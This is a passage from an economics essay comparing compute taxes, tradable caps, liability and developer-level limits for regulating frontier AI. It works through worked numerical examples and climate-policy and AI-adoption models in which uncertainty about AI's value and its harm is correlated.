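
R < 1/β − 2μ/α.

Multiplying through by β turns this into the static test, with βR in place of b/f and φ = βμ/α. The cap is ideal when φ = 1, that is, when α = βμ. Karp and Traeger prove that if damage rises more than in proportion to the stock, such an α always exists and is below 1. Under that condition, some rate of adoption makes a cap ideal however flat the damage curve is.

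R and μ are not independent of each other:

μ = βδρR / (1 − βδρ + βR).

If either the stock or the surprise vanishes within one period, δρ is zero and so is μ. μ is also zero when R is zero, which happens if harm accumulates but each unit does the same harm however large the stock is. But μ can be substantial even when R is tiny if the stock and the surprise are both nearly permanent and the regulator cares about the distant future, because 1 − βδρ is then tiny too. The small slope matters more in this case because it raises harm in every later period.

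Cost and damage are perfectly correlated in this model because the same innovation shifts both. In Stavins's ozone example, an outside cause, sunshine, was needed to connect them. In a later paper, *The role of information and market concentration in regulation*, Karp (2025) argues that economists should treat positively correlated shocks as the leading case instead of a special one. That is reasonable for greenhouse gases, where both kinds of persistence are well established.

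### What the model implies for carbon dioxide

Karp and Traeger treat warming and technology shocks as permanent and let the regulator revise its policy every five years. In their baseline, warming of 2°C costs 1 percent of world output and society discounts the future at 1.5 percent a year. In one alternative, each trillion tonnes of carbon causes 2.5°C of warming instead of 1.65°C. In another, damage is more convex, starting only after 1°C of warming but reaching 5 percent of output at 3°C.

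| Scenario at 1.5 percent | A cap beats a tax if α is below | A cap is ideal if α is |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Stronger climate response | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| More convex damage | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| Both | any α | 0.52 |

The slopes alone would overwhelmingly favor a tax, because R is only about 0.015 in the baseline. A cap remains a plausible choice only because the damage curve shifts. The last column of the table also gives φ if firms adopt every innovation immediately. If adoption is slower, φ is that value divided by the share of innovations adopted within five years. In the baseline, φ is therefore 0.15 with immediate adoption, 0.3 if that share is half, and 0.5 if it is 30 percent.

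With immediate adoption, the baseline loss from the regulator's ignorance is about 27 times as large under a cap as under a tax. With half adopted, it is about five times as large. But in earlier work, Karp and Traeger estimated α by comparing carbon emissions with green patents and got about 0.3, which makes the two instruments almost exactly equal in the baseline and favors a cap in the other three scenarios. One regression is weak evidence for a number that matters this much, and Karp and Traeger don't conclude that caps are always better for carbon dioxide.

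With a discount rate of 0.5 percent, the cap outperforms the tax in all four scenarios at any rate of adoption. Future harm then counts for more, and baseline φ rises to about 0.5 even if firms adopt everything immediately. People who disagree about how much the future matters may therefore also disagree about whether to use a tax or a cap, a connection the original slope rule does not show.

### Why earlier studies favored a tax

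Economists had good reasons for the older view that a tax on carbon dioxide is better than a cap. One year's emissions barely change the large stock of carbon dioxide, so marginal damage is almost flat within a year. *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* (Newell and Pizer, 1998) adapted Weitzman's formula to pollutants that accumulate like this and found that a tax's advantage over a cap was almost five times the cap's entire welfare gain.

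They did include persistent cost shocks, but the regulator in their model chooses the whole path of taxes or caps at the start and never revises it. Under a tax, a lasting shock then pushes emissions off course in the same direction every year, and the errors accumulate in the stock. This helps the cap, but not enough to change the ranking. The link that Karp and Traeger found depends instead on a later regulator who sees the shock and responds to it. Karp and Zhang (2005), in *Regulation of Stock Externalities with Correlated Abatement Costs*, had already let the regulator learn about costs in this way and found that persistence favored caps, but had not explained why.

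*Stocks & Shocks* (Parsons and Taschini, 2011) makes a simpler argument. It fixes total emissions over many periods and looks for the cheapest way to divide them up. Suppose developers may use 300 units of compute over ten years, or 30 a year. If compute is worth 10 more per unit in the first year only, they should use 34.5 units that year and 29.5 in each of the others. A tax of 40 per unit would lead them to use 35 that year, which is nearly right. If compute is worth 10 more per unit in all ten years, there is no reason to move units from one year to another, so the ideal is still 30 a year. An annual cap achieves this, while an unchanged tax would lead developers to use too much from the start.

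Parsons and Taschini conclude that the familiar argument that stock pollution favors taxes holds only if every shock is temporary. With permanent shocks, they consider the choice between taxes and caps an open empirical question again. Their claim is more cautious than Karp and Traeger's and needs fewer assumptions.

Newell and Pizer also argued that if marginal damage rises steeply enough to justify a cap, it usually rises steeply enough to justify deep cuts. They concluded that a government that wants to cut emissions by less than about 40 percent should normally use a tax, except where the stock is less than twenty times the annual flow or where costs and benefits diverge by more than 10 percent a year.

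Frontier AI easily falls under the first exception. Epoch AI found that the training compute of individual frontier models grew fivefold a year. If total training compute grows at the same rate, the compute used in all earlier years adds up to only a quarter of this year's. One year of activity can then change the stock greatly, and there is no reason to expect marginal damage to be flat. The main reason for preferring a carbon tax therefore doesn't apply to AI, even before considering the correlation between cost and damage uncertainty.

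### Whether harm from AI accumulates

The link holds for AI only if some stock lasts from one period to the next. Installed hardware is the closest match to carbon dioxide. A robot built this year under Plan A, for example, would still be in use in later years. If the danger depends on how many robots there are, a lasting rise in their value means more of them later and more harm from each one added now.

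Training compute is a harder case. When a developer offers a model only through its own servers, it can withdraw the model, which ends most of the misuse. Nobody can recall open weights, but better models soon supersede them. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months on cyber tests, so a thief who stole a frontier model today would gain something that outsiders would probably have had within a year anyway. The theft could do great damage in the meantime, but little of its effect would remain after two years.

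In the two-year example, φ is 0.2 × δρ/α, where δ is the share of the first year's compute that still counts toward the harm and ρ is the share of the surprise that survives. If a tenth of the compute still counts and everything else lasts, φ is only 0.02. Knowledge may last much longer than any particular model. If each generation of models builds on methods and data from the one before, a unit of compute used today raises capability in every later period, and δ could be close to 1.

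The damage curve also has to get steeper as the stock grows. This is plausible for loss of control, if the danger rises sharply as AI systems become more capable or more numerous. It is doubtful for some kinds of misuse. Once one public model can help an attacker find software flaws, a second model with the same skill may add little. When each addition does less harm than the last, the link reverses, because a lasting rise in the value of compute means more such models later, which reduces the harm from today's addition. If marginal damage in the two-year example were 70 − 0.5S instead of 10 + 0.5S, the planned activity would be the same but φ would be about −0.33, and the case for a tax would be stronger.

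### Whether surprises about AI last

A permanent discovery can cause only a temporary surprise. If a laboratory finds a method a year earlier than the regulator expected, compute is worth more than forecast for a year, and then its value matches the forecast again. If the models after Claude Mythos Preview return to the old trend in cyber capability, its seven-month lead over that trend will be gone before a regulator with two-year periods next sets its tax. If the trend has become steeper, the surprise will grow instead, which has the same effect as slow adoption.

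Other shocks, such as a chip shortage or a burst of investor enthusiasm, fade more predictably. Karp and Traeger leave business cycles out of their ranking because a regulator can observe them and write a rule that adjusts the tax or cap. Writing such a rule for technology is much harder because firms often keep their innovations private.

Developers could adopt improvements faster than their customers do. A laboratory can apply a better training method to its next model within months, but businesses may need years to reorganize their work around what that model can do. The value of training compute depends on both. For a regulator that revises its policy every two years, α might be close to 1 for a purely technical improvement and much lower for one whose value depends on customers changing their habits.

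If either the stock or the surprise fades before the next revision, the regulator can ignore this mechanism and use the static test with the φ from other sources. If both last, their effect adds to that φ. Suppose better algorithms immediately make each unit of compute more harmful, giving a φ of 0.3, and lasting effects contribute another 0.25. The total of 0.55 is enough to make a cap better at every ratio of slopes, though neither effect is enough by itself.

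Developers outside the scheme can make the effect much larger. Berreby, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Prices versus Quantities Revisited*, extend Karp and Traeger's model with a foreign economy that does not regulate emissions. The same innovations reach both economies, so a surprise that raises emissions at home also raises them abroad. They find that the larger the foreign economy, the stronger the case for a cap at home.

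If the two-year example also includes an untaxed foreign AI industry as large as the domestic one, and the innovation raises the value of compute by 10 in both years, foreign developers add 5 units each year. Those 10 units raise the harm from domestic compute by 4, and φ rises from 0.2 to 0.6, so the cap does better than the tax. With a foreign industry half as large, the two do equally well. These results assume that methods cross borders easily and that the regulator worries about the world's total compute. The second assumption seems right for loss of control or pandemics but less so for harms that stay within one country. A domestic cap only keeps domestic developers from adding to the total when foreign use is unexpectedly high, and does not restrain foreign developers.

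### How often the regulator can revise its policy

Five years may be a reasonable regulatory period for carbon dioxide, but it is extremely long for AI. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tracks how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that models can complete. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the task length at which models succeed half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software tasks. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year, a hundredfold over the two years of a US Congress, and about a hundred-thousandfold over five years.

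A legislature can allow for growth it expects by writing into law a tax rate or cap that changes every quarter, but this schedule will not correct for errors in the forecast. Suppose the legislature expects the length of tasks that models can handle to double every 3.6 months, and it actually doubles every 3 months. After half a year, models can handle tasks about 26 percent longer than planned, and after two years, about two and a half times as long as planned. Task length does not measure the value of compute or the harm it does, but errors in forecasting either one could easily compound in the same way.

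More frequent revision would keep these errors small. It would also affect whether taxes or caps do better, though it isn't entirely clear which it would favor. Karp and Traeger report that earlier studies found that shorter regulatory periods favor taxes. A regulator that can correct a tax quickly limits the harm that builds up while the rate is wrong.

In their own model, however, α is the share of an innovation that firms adopt within one period, so a shorter period makes α smaller, which favors a cap. With one-year periods and permanent shocks, the baseline threshold rises only from 0.30 to 0.32, while firms surely adopt less of an innovation in one year than in five. For lasting shocks that spread slowly, faster revision could therefore strengthen the case for a cap, though the choice would matter less because the regulator would correct any error sooner. With long periods, developers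 adopt most innovations within the period and fewer surprises outlast it, so this source of correlation weakens, but a wrong choice does more damage.

The possibility of revision also affects what developers do today, at least under a cap that lets them save permits or borrow from future allowances. A permit is then worth what developers expect it to be worth next year, so today's price already reflects the revision they expect. Pizer and Prest study this case in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating* (2019).

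Suppose again that an innovation raises the value of compute by 10 in both years and that developers adopt it at once. They know that the regulator will issue enough extra permits in the second year to bring the permit price to 43.3, so they borrow permits until the first-year price is also 43.3. This happens at 33.3 units, which is the ideal level, whereas the tax of 40 leads to 35. Pizer and Prest show that if firms predict revisions accurately and the government maximizes welfare, a cap with trading across time can achieve the best possible outcome. A tax cannot do this because this year's rate is not linked to the rate firms expect next year.

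Political noise can undo this advantage. If developers expect the next legislature to abolish the cap and make permits worthless next year, they will use all the permits they have saved or can borrow now. With unlimited borrowing, activity in the example would rise to 55 units, the same as with no regulation. Under the tax it would stay at 35, because developers would still owe 40 per unit this year. Pizer and Prest find that the preference shifts back toward taxes when governments set policy inefficiently or firms predict it badly. Both seem likely in the first years of any AI scheme, when developers would have no past revisions to learn from.

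Saved compute permits also pose a problem because algorithms become more efficient. A saved permit to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide still allows one tonne next year. But if algorithms become ten times as efficient in a year, which was Epoch AI's best guess, a compute permit saved for that year allows ten times as much capability. A regulator that cares about capability would have to let saved permits lose most of their value each year, or limit how many developers can carry over. Either rule would weaken the link between this year's permit price and next year's, and that link is what makes trading across time useful in Pizer and Prest's analysis.

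## Models of AI regulation in which benefit and harm are linked

Economists have built several models in which AI's benefits and harms have a common source. In one, faster progress raises both what AI produces and the damage a disaster would do. In another, a single unknown fact determines whether a technology is safe and profitable or harmful and unprofitable. Few of these models compare a tax with a tradable cap, but they show how a link between value and danger can change the ideal amount of activity. Some define activity as the share of the economy that uses AI, and others as the amount of development or compute.

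### Faster growth and slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might cause a disaster. Activity in their model is the share of sectors that use the technology. In their numerical example, the new technology starts out as productive as the old one but improves faster. There is a 20 percent chance that it has undiscovered harmful uses. If it does, the disaster strikes after 20 years on average. Each sector still using the technology then suffers yearly damage of one to five times its output, and half of the sectors using it cannot switch back.

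Society becomes more confident as years pass without a disaster. Let Q_O and Q_N be what a sector produces in a year with the old and the new technology, g_O and g_N their growth rates, and r the discount rate. A sector whose damage would be D times its output should adopt once

Q_N − Q_O > p × [Q_O/(r − g_O) + (D − 1)Q_N/(r − g_N)],

where p is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and traps the sector. The left side is this year's gain from the new technology. The right side is the expected loss, which includes the old technology's output and the excess of damage over the new technology's output, in every later year.

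Faster growth greatly increases the last term. At a discount rate of 4 percent, a loss that starts at 1 a year has a present value of 71 if it grows by 2.6 percent a year and 500 if it grows by 3.8 percent. The benefits of a safe technology grow too, but society can get nearly all of them after waiting a few years, whereas it cannot undo a disaster in a sector that cannot switch back.

With Acemoglu and Lensman's numbers, the ideal share of sectors using the technology is:

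| Year | Productivity grows 2.6 percent a year | Productivity grows 3.8 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 percent | 5 percent |
| 30 | 29 percent | 14 percent |
| 40 | 78 percent | 30 percent |

Full adoption takes about 40 years with slower growth and almost 60 with faster growth. In the first decades, faster growth speeds up adoption slightly because the new technology pulls ahead of the old one sooner. Later, the larger potential damage outweighs this effect and slows adoption.

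The change of direction corresponds to φ = 1, above which the ideal level of activity falls as value rises. For a sector that is just worth converting in year 20 under slower growth, faster growth would raise the yearly gain from 0.13 to 0.43 of the old technology's output, and the expected loss from 0.13 to 0.30. The loss rises about 0.6 times as much as the gain, so the sector should still convert. For a sector that is just worth converting in year 30, the loss rises about 2.3 times as much as the gain, so it should wait.

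The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model knows the growth rate in advance, whereas φ measures only surprises. But if a regulator set a fixed tax on use expecting slower growth, and growth turned out faster, the tax would let more sectors adopt in year 30 even though fewer should. A cap on the number of sectors would hold adoption steady, but it would still be too loose.

Three changes to the assumptions can reverse the result. The first is a higher discount rate. In the example, the faster growth rate is almost as high as the 4 percent discount rate. If the discount rate is 5 percent instead, full adoption takes about 32 years with faster growth and 36 with slower growth. Acemoglu and Lensman identify the other two changes. If a sector produces more with the technology than it loses in a disaster, faster growth makes adoption in that sector more attractive. If damage doesn't grow with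 productivity, faster growth always speeds up ideal adoption.

They argue that damage from AI probably grows with capability, since a more capable system does more harm in the wrong hands. That seems right for cyberattacks. But it is an assumption of the model, and the evidence on AI can't support the stronger assumption that damage is strictly proportional to output.

### Taxes and restrictions by sector

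Firms in this model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax on use can correct this if each sector pays its own rate, equal to the expected damage its firms do not bear. The rate rises with productivity and falls as society grows more confident that the technology is safe. In their example, it initially falls by 1.4 percent a year with slower growth and by only 0.2 percent with faster growth. If productivity grew faster than society learned, the tax would eventually rise without end. A regulator that fixed the rate for several years could easily leave it far too low.

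Setting a separate tax rate for each sector would take a great deal of information. A single rate achieves the ideal only if the sectors that could do the most harm to society would also bear the most harm themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman give disinformation as a counterexample, because it may be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. If the most dangerous sectors bear the least harm, they are the first to adopt AI under any single tax. The best single tax then prevents every sector from adopting AI until a certain date and allows all of them to adopt it afterward.

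Under what Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, sectors with low potential harm may adopt the technology freely, while the government bars the others from adopting it until a set date. They prove that some policy of this kind improves on no regulation whenever firms ignore part of the harm. Combining a sandbox with a tax generally works better than using either alone, because the tax slows adoption and the sandbox changes which sectors adopt first.

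A tradable cap on total use would have the same weakness as a single tax, because firms that expected to bear little of the harm would bid the most for permits. When some uses are much more dangerous than others, a regulator may gain more by restricting a few uses than by choosing correctly between a tax and a cap on total use.

### Learning about harm through use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about danger simply by waiting. Gans (2024) replies in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that some harms are discovered only when people use the technology, so society cannot learn about them by waiting.

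Suppose using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 26 percent chance that AI is harmful and also does damage of 40 per period. Society values the second period at 0.9 times the first. Expected damage is 10.4 per period, more than the benefit, so if nobody could learn whether AI is harmful, it would be best not to use AI at all.

If using AI everywhere in the first period would reveal whether it is harmful, and society could then stop, society should use AI everywhere from the start. Society would lose 0.4 on average in the first period, in return for a 74 percent chance of gaining 10 in the second.

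If society cannot give up AI where it has already adopted it, and the chance of discovering the harm equals the share of the economy using AI, the ideal share in the first period is about 47 percent when the chance that AI is harmful is 26 percent. If the chance of harm is 20 percent, full use would be worthwhile without any learning, but the prospect of learning lowers the ideal share to about 69 percent. Learning through use therefore raises the ideal share for a pessimist and lowers it for an optimist.

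Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", in which researchers can discover harm without wide adoption. Lab learning gives society no extra reason to adopt early, and it is a reason to wait if adoption is irreversible. AISI's cyber tests, which can measure whether a model can attack a network, are an example of lab learning. But Gans points out that laboratories may miss harms that depend on how people respond to a technology, such as students losing motivation.

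A tax or cap strict enough to nearly stop the use of AI also prevents the regulator from learning through use how dangerous AI is. This is a reason to make the policy less strict when harms start small and society can stop them, but a poor reason to risk a catastrophe, because the regulator could first learn of the danger from the catastrophe itself.

### A fixed fee and a hard limit

A developer often learns about danger before the regulator does. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a regulator that doesn't know what the developer will learn, when, or whether it will learn anything. Activity in the model is how far the developer takes the technology, such as the size of the largest model it trains. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody can undo development. Given the same information, the developer always wants to go at least as far as the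 regulator does.

The regulator may charge any amount for each level of development. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the schedule of charges with the best worst-case result across every way the developer might learn. They prove that a simple schedule achieves this. The developer pays a fixed fee to take part and nothing more for development up to a limit, which it may not exceed.

For example, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is harmful. If the developer takes it to level L, its profit is 20L − L² if the technology is beneficial and −L² if it is harmful. A harmful technology also costs other people 40 per level. Before anyone learns anything about whether it is harmful, expected profit is 16L − L² and expected harm to others is 8L. The difference, 8L − L², is greatest at level 4, so the regulator sets the limit there. The fee is 48, all of the developer's expected profit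 at that level. Expected harm is 32, so the public gains 16 on average.

No schedule can guarantee the public more than 16. If the developer learns nothing, the two sides have at most 16 to share, and the developer will not take part at an expected loss.

Under the fee and limit, the public's average gain is also never below 16. Once the developer has paid the fee, it stops early only if it learns something bad enough to make further development unprofitable. The regulator is more cautious, so it would want the developer to stop then too. For example, if the developer always discovers the truth at level 2, it stops there when the technology is harmful and continues to level 4 when it is beneficial, which raises the public's average gain from 16 to 32. A tax on each level would interfere with this decision, because the developer might stop to avoid the tax when continuing was better for everyone.

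The regulator needs to know the developer's possible profits to calculate this fee. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that if the regulator knows only a range of possibilities, a fixed fee and a hard limit are still best, with the fee low enough that even the least profitable type of developer would take part. The same kind of policy is best if the developer chooses how much to spend on learning and the regulator doesn't know what learning costs.

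### How a linear tax can fail without bound

A linear tax charges the same amount for every unit of development. It can go badly wrong if the developer becomes slightly optimistic and values every unit equally. Suppose the developer gains 10 per unit if the technology is beneficial and loses 30 per unit if it is harmful. In the harmful case, the technology also does damage to others equal to the square of the number of units.

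Without a tax, the developer continues if it is more than 75 percent sure that the technology is beneficial. A tax of 2 per unit raises this threshold to 80 percent. If early tests make the developer 81 percent sure, it goes as far as it can. If that is 10 units, society, including the developer, has an expected gain of 5. The expected result is a loss of 1,660 at 100 units and 187,600 at 1,000 units.

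Raising the tax doesn't solve the problem. Under any tax below 10, a developer that is confident enough that its technology is beneficial continues without limit, even if it isn't certain. A tax of 10 or more stops all development, even by a developer that is certain.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also work out the worst way for a developer to learn. At first it learns nothing. Then bad news becomes possible at each further step, and if none arrives, the developer becomes just confident enough to take the next step. This reasoning is correct, because a lack of accidents is evidence of safety. But if the technology is harmful, the damage can grow faster than the chance that the developer is still mistaken falls. In one example with no regulation and a risk-averse developer and regulator, the regulator's expected loss is unbounded if its risk aversion is more than twice the developer's.

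A hard limit does so well in the linear example because each unit is worth the same to the developer, so f is zero, while the harm from each further unit keeps rising. This is an extreme version of the nearly flat abatement cost curve that made Weitzman wary of taxes. Good news in this model raises the developer's expected profit and lowers the expected harm, so value and danger are negatively correlated. Such a correlation usually favors a tax, but a moderate one is not enough to offset the effect of a zero f.

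If each further unit is worth less than the last, as in the running example, a linear tax eventually stops the developer, so the loss is bounded. The danger is therefore greatest when returns to further development stay high. A tax can also protect the public if its rate rises steeply enough with each unit. The hard limit is the extreme case of such a tax, with a rate that jumps from zero to a prohibitive level.

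### Moving the limit as the regulator learns

The fixed limit holds back even a developer with excellent evidence that its technology is safe. The regulator cannot solve this by asking developers how strong their evidence is, because a developer with weak evidence would have an incentive to claim strong evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that asking for reports cannot improve the result the regulator can guarantee.

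They find that the limit should instead change with the regulator's beliefs. In the example with a limit of 4, the joint value is greatest at 10 − 30q, where q is the probability that the technology is harmful. The limit would rise to 7 if the regulator's tests lowered q from 20 to 10 percent, and fall to zero if they raised q to one third. These figures leave out the value of continuing in order to learn more, which the full rule includes. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Koh and Sanguanmoo find in newer work that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee.

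The limit applies to a single developer, like Kang's limits on individual users, so a tradable cap cannot replace it. Under a tradable cap, an overconfident developer could buy its rivals' permits and go far past the level the regulator considered safe. But a ceiling for each developer would be hard to enforce if companies could split up. Faivre and Cen warn that rules based on training compute give firms a reason to restructure to avoid the cutoff.

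### Charging for harm after it happens

Liability makes developers pay for harm after it occurs, so the regulator does not have to estimate the harm in advance. This could remove much of the problem that correlation causes.

In the earlier example, surprises of 10 in value and 8 in damage have the same sign three times in four, and the expected loss is 18.05 under the tax and 16.8 under the cap. If developers instead have to pay for all the harm they do, and know the damage surprise when they choose how much compute to use, they choose the ideal amount and the loss is zero.

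Developers may not know the damage shock in advance. But if they know that harm tends to rise with value, they will expect damages to be 4 higher per unit when compute is worth 10 more. They then use 32.4 units, compared with 35 under the tax, and the expected loss falls to 9.6. Liability in effect leaves developers to estimate φ and gives them a financial reason to do so accurately.

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) compares liability with three other policies in a model where two technologies compete, either may be harmful, and research improves them in steps. Gans finds that liability does at least as well as a tax, a tax at least as well as a ban on use, and a ban on use better than a ban on research. The research ban comes last because it stops a harmful technology from improving but leaves people free to use it.

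A tax can work better than a ban on use because a harmful technology may become worth using. Suppose the technology causes harm of 15 and produces benefits of 10 after one advance or 20 after two. A tax of 15 deters people from using it after one advance but not after two, which is the right outcome in both cases. Gans concludes that it can make sense to do more research on a technology known to be harmful, so that its benefits come to exceed its harm.

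This argument depends on harm staying the same as the technology improves. If harm is always 1.5 times output, the first version causes a net loss of 5 and the second a net loss of 10, so no amount of progress makes the technology worth using. Gans also considers this case, and the result is closer to Acemoglu and Lensman's conclusion that faster progress can be a reason for more caution.

Liability does better than the tax in Gans's model because the regulator can tax a technology only once there is evidence of harm. An untested rival technology may also be dangerous, but it goes untaxed and so attracts too many users. Under liability, people who expect to pay for any future harm take that possibility into account. Gans shows that, under certain assumptions about research, a tax on expected harm would give the best outcome if the government were willing to impose it before it had proof.

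### Liability for catastrophic losses

In Gans's model, payments cannot exceed the surplus that a technology generates, so liability is too weak when the harm is larger than the surplus. Gans notes that another study of AI regulation, by Guerreiro and colleagues, found that liability is ideal only if it is unlimited.

A company worth $1 trillion might, for example, take a 1 percent risk of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company expects to pay at most 1 percent of its value, or $10 billion. Liability also gives it no reason to prefer a $10 trillion disaster to a $100 trillion one, since either would bankrupt it. The worst disasters might also leave no court to order payment.

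Koh and Sanguanmoo show how the problem depends on scale with an example in which the harm a developer ignores equals the square of its level of development. If the developer can pay at most 100, liability covers this harm up to level 10. If it can pay 400, liability covers it only up to level 20. Quadrupling what the developer can pay therefore only doubles the range in which it has the right incentives. Above that range, further development adds harm without increasing what the developer pays.

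They show that a fixed fee and a hard limit can address the gap that capped liability leaves. Gans likewise finds a stronger case for prohibition when harm is so large that no likely improvement could outweigh it. Liability could handle ordinary accidents, and a cap or individual limits could handle catastrophes. A regulator choosing between a tax and a cap would then need to estimate φ only for the harm that developers cannot pay for. That φ could be quite different from φ for AI as a whole, because losses too large for any company to pay may come from different capabilities than everyday accidents do.

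### What a higher compute price does to safety

A tax on compute and the permit price under a cap both make every use of compute more expensive, including safety research. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask when a higher price makes a disaster less likely.

In this model, activity is the compute that competing developers buy and divide between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning the race, while more safety lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt all of them. Performance is proportional to the compute used for it raised to the power m. Safety is measured as the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. It is proportional to the compute used for safety raised to the power a, divided by performance raised to the power k. A higher k therefore makes a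 powerful system harder to keep safe.

For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher compute price increases safety if and only if

k > a/m.

Doubling the compute a developer spends on both performance and safety multiplies safety by 2 raised to the power a − km. If a and m are both 0.5, the threshold is k = 1. Starting from a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster, doubling compute lowers the chance to about 88 percent if k is 1.5 and raises it to about 91 percent if k is 0.5. A higher price has the opposite effect in each case, because developers buy less compute.

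In Jensen and colleagues' model, cheap chips are dangerous only if safety gets harder quickly enough as performance improves. If it doesn't, more compute makes the race safer, and either a tax or a cap would increase the risk. They cite some evidence that safety improves with compute on certain benchmarks, but there was far less research on this than on performance. They solved the model numerically, so the condition summarizes their results for the cases they computed.

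Cheaper chips move developers along the damage curve without shifting it, so they do not create a correlated shock. The curve would shift only if the same amount of compute became more dangerous, for example because k turned out higher than the regulator expected.

Jensen and colleagues also consider charging developers different prices. A small subsidy to one developer can reduce safety, but a large enough one can bring the chance of a disaster as close to zero as the regulator likes. The subsidized developer gets so far ahead that it no longer has to worry about rivals and can spend its cheap compute on safety. When developers differ in how efficiently they improve performance, subsidizing the more efficient one is often better, because helping the less efficient one can make the race closer.

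The subsidy result conflicts with the case for a ceiling on each developer. Equal ceilings would stop any one company from going dangerously far, but they could also keep rivals close and encourage them to neglect safety. The better policy depends on whether a regulator fears an overconfident leader more than a close race. The subsidy result also assumes that the leader would suffer from a disaster and use its lead to prevent one.

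*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also has developers use the same compute for progress and safety. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers the risk from frontier development, but nobody knows in advance how productive it will be. Following Weitzman, the paper compares rules on compute that each fix one outcome and leave another uncertain. If safety research proves unproductive, a ceiling on risk would delay development, whereas a deadline for development would allow more risk.

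That is close to a comparison of prices and quantities for AI, but the uncertainty is about the productivity of safety research rather than about both AI's value and its danger. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of a compute tax and a tradable cap when uncertainty about AI's value is correlated with uncertainty about its danger.

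## Caps and taxes that adjust to what firms reveal

A regulator that sets one tax rate or one cap for a whole period makes no use of what developers reveal in the meantime. Surprises about the value of compute change the permit price under a cap and the amount of compute used under a tax. The regulator can write a rule in advance that releases or withdraws permits as the price moves, and a good rule does better than either fixed instrument. But the right rule depends on φ, and positive correlation calls for a much less flexible rule than the one usually recommended, which follows the marginal damage curve.

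### What the permit price reveals

Activity, E, is still the compute that developers use in a year to train frontier models. In the running example, marginal abatement cost is 100 + θ − 2E, so under a cap of 30 units developers bid the permit price to 40 + θ. A price of 50 means that θ is +10. Developers don't have to report anything to the regulator, because each knows what compute is worth to it and trading combines that knowledge into the permit price.

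A regulator that knows φ can use the price to infer the part of the damage shock, η, that moves with θ. The price doesn't reveal η directly, because developers don't pay for damage. If φ is 0.8, a price of 50 under the fixed cap means that the harm from each unit of compute is probably 8 higher than expected.

### Deriving the rule

Let marginal damage be c + φθ + bE. The ideal change in activity, e, makes the value of the last unit equal to the harm it does. This requires θ − fe = φθ + be, so

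e = (1 − φ)θ/(f + b).

The permit price then changes by

θ − fe = (b + fφ)θ/(f + b).

Dividing the change in activity by the change in price gives the number of permits the regulator should add for each unit rise in the price:

(1 − φ)/(b + fφ).

The shock θ has cancelled out, so the regulator can announce the rule before anyone knows its value. With f = 2, b = 0.5, φ = 0.8 and θ = +10, the permit price rises by 8.4, to 48.4, and the number of permits rises by 0.8, to 30.8. Marginal damage at 30.8 permits is also 48.4 (25 + 8 + 15.4).

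The table shows how the ideal response to the same shock changes with φ.

| φ | Ideal activity when θ is +10 | Permit price | Permits added per unit rise in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 35 | 40 | unlimited (a fixed tax) |
| 0 | 34 | 42 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 32.4 | 45.2 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 30.8 | 48.4 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 30 | 50 | 0 (a fixed cap) |
| 1.2 | 29.2 | 51.6 | −0.07 |

When φ is zero, the rule follows the marginal damage curve. Burtraw, Holt and colleagues (2022) propose putting this version into practice in *Price-Responsive Allowance Supply in Emissions Markets*, and trace the idea to Roberts and Spence's work in the 1970s. As φ rises toward 1, the supply of permits should respond less to the price. When φ exceeds 1, a high price is a reason to withdraw permits.

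At the other end, a φ below −b/f would require the price to fall as the regulator releases more permits. A permit market would be unstable under such a rule, because a small drop in price would lead the regulator to release more permits than developers wanted, and the price would drop further. A tax whose rate fell as total compute rose could still work.

### When the regulator misjudges φ

A regulator that uses this rule has to pick a value for φ, which may be wrong. If it picks g, activity changes by (1 − g)θ/(f + b), and the expected loss from the mistake is

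σ²(g − φ)²/(2(f + b)),

where σ² is the variance of θ. In the running example, this is 20(g − φ)².

The two fixed instruments fit the same formula. A fixed cap is the rule for g = 1, and a fixed tax is the rule for g = −b/f. The better of the two is the one whose g is closer to the true φ, and they tie when φ is at the midpoint, (1 − b/f)/2.

This makes an intermediate rule attractive to a regulator with a poor estimate of φ. Suppose it believes only that φ is between 0 and 0.8. A rule with g = 0.4 costs at most 3.2, whereas the cap could cost 20 and the tax about 22. If φ were near either end of the range, one of the fixed instruments would be slightly better than the rule, but the regulator wouldn't know which end φ was near.

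These figures leave out damage shocks unrelated to θ, which cause the same loss under every rule. In the earlier case where surprises in value and harm have the same sign three times in four, the rule for 0.4 and liability both have an expected loss of 9.6.

Getting φ badly wrong can make a flexible instrument worse than a crude one. *The choice of environmental policy instruments under correlated uncertainty* (Shrestha, 2001) compares an ordinary tax, a quantity limit and a nonlinear tax that follows the expected marginal benefit of pollution control. Shrestha finds that the nonlinear tax is best when shocks are independent, but that when they are correlated, each of the three instruments is best in a different range of parameter values.

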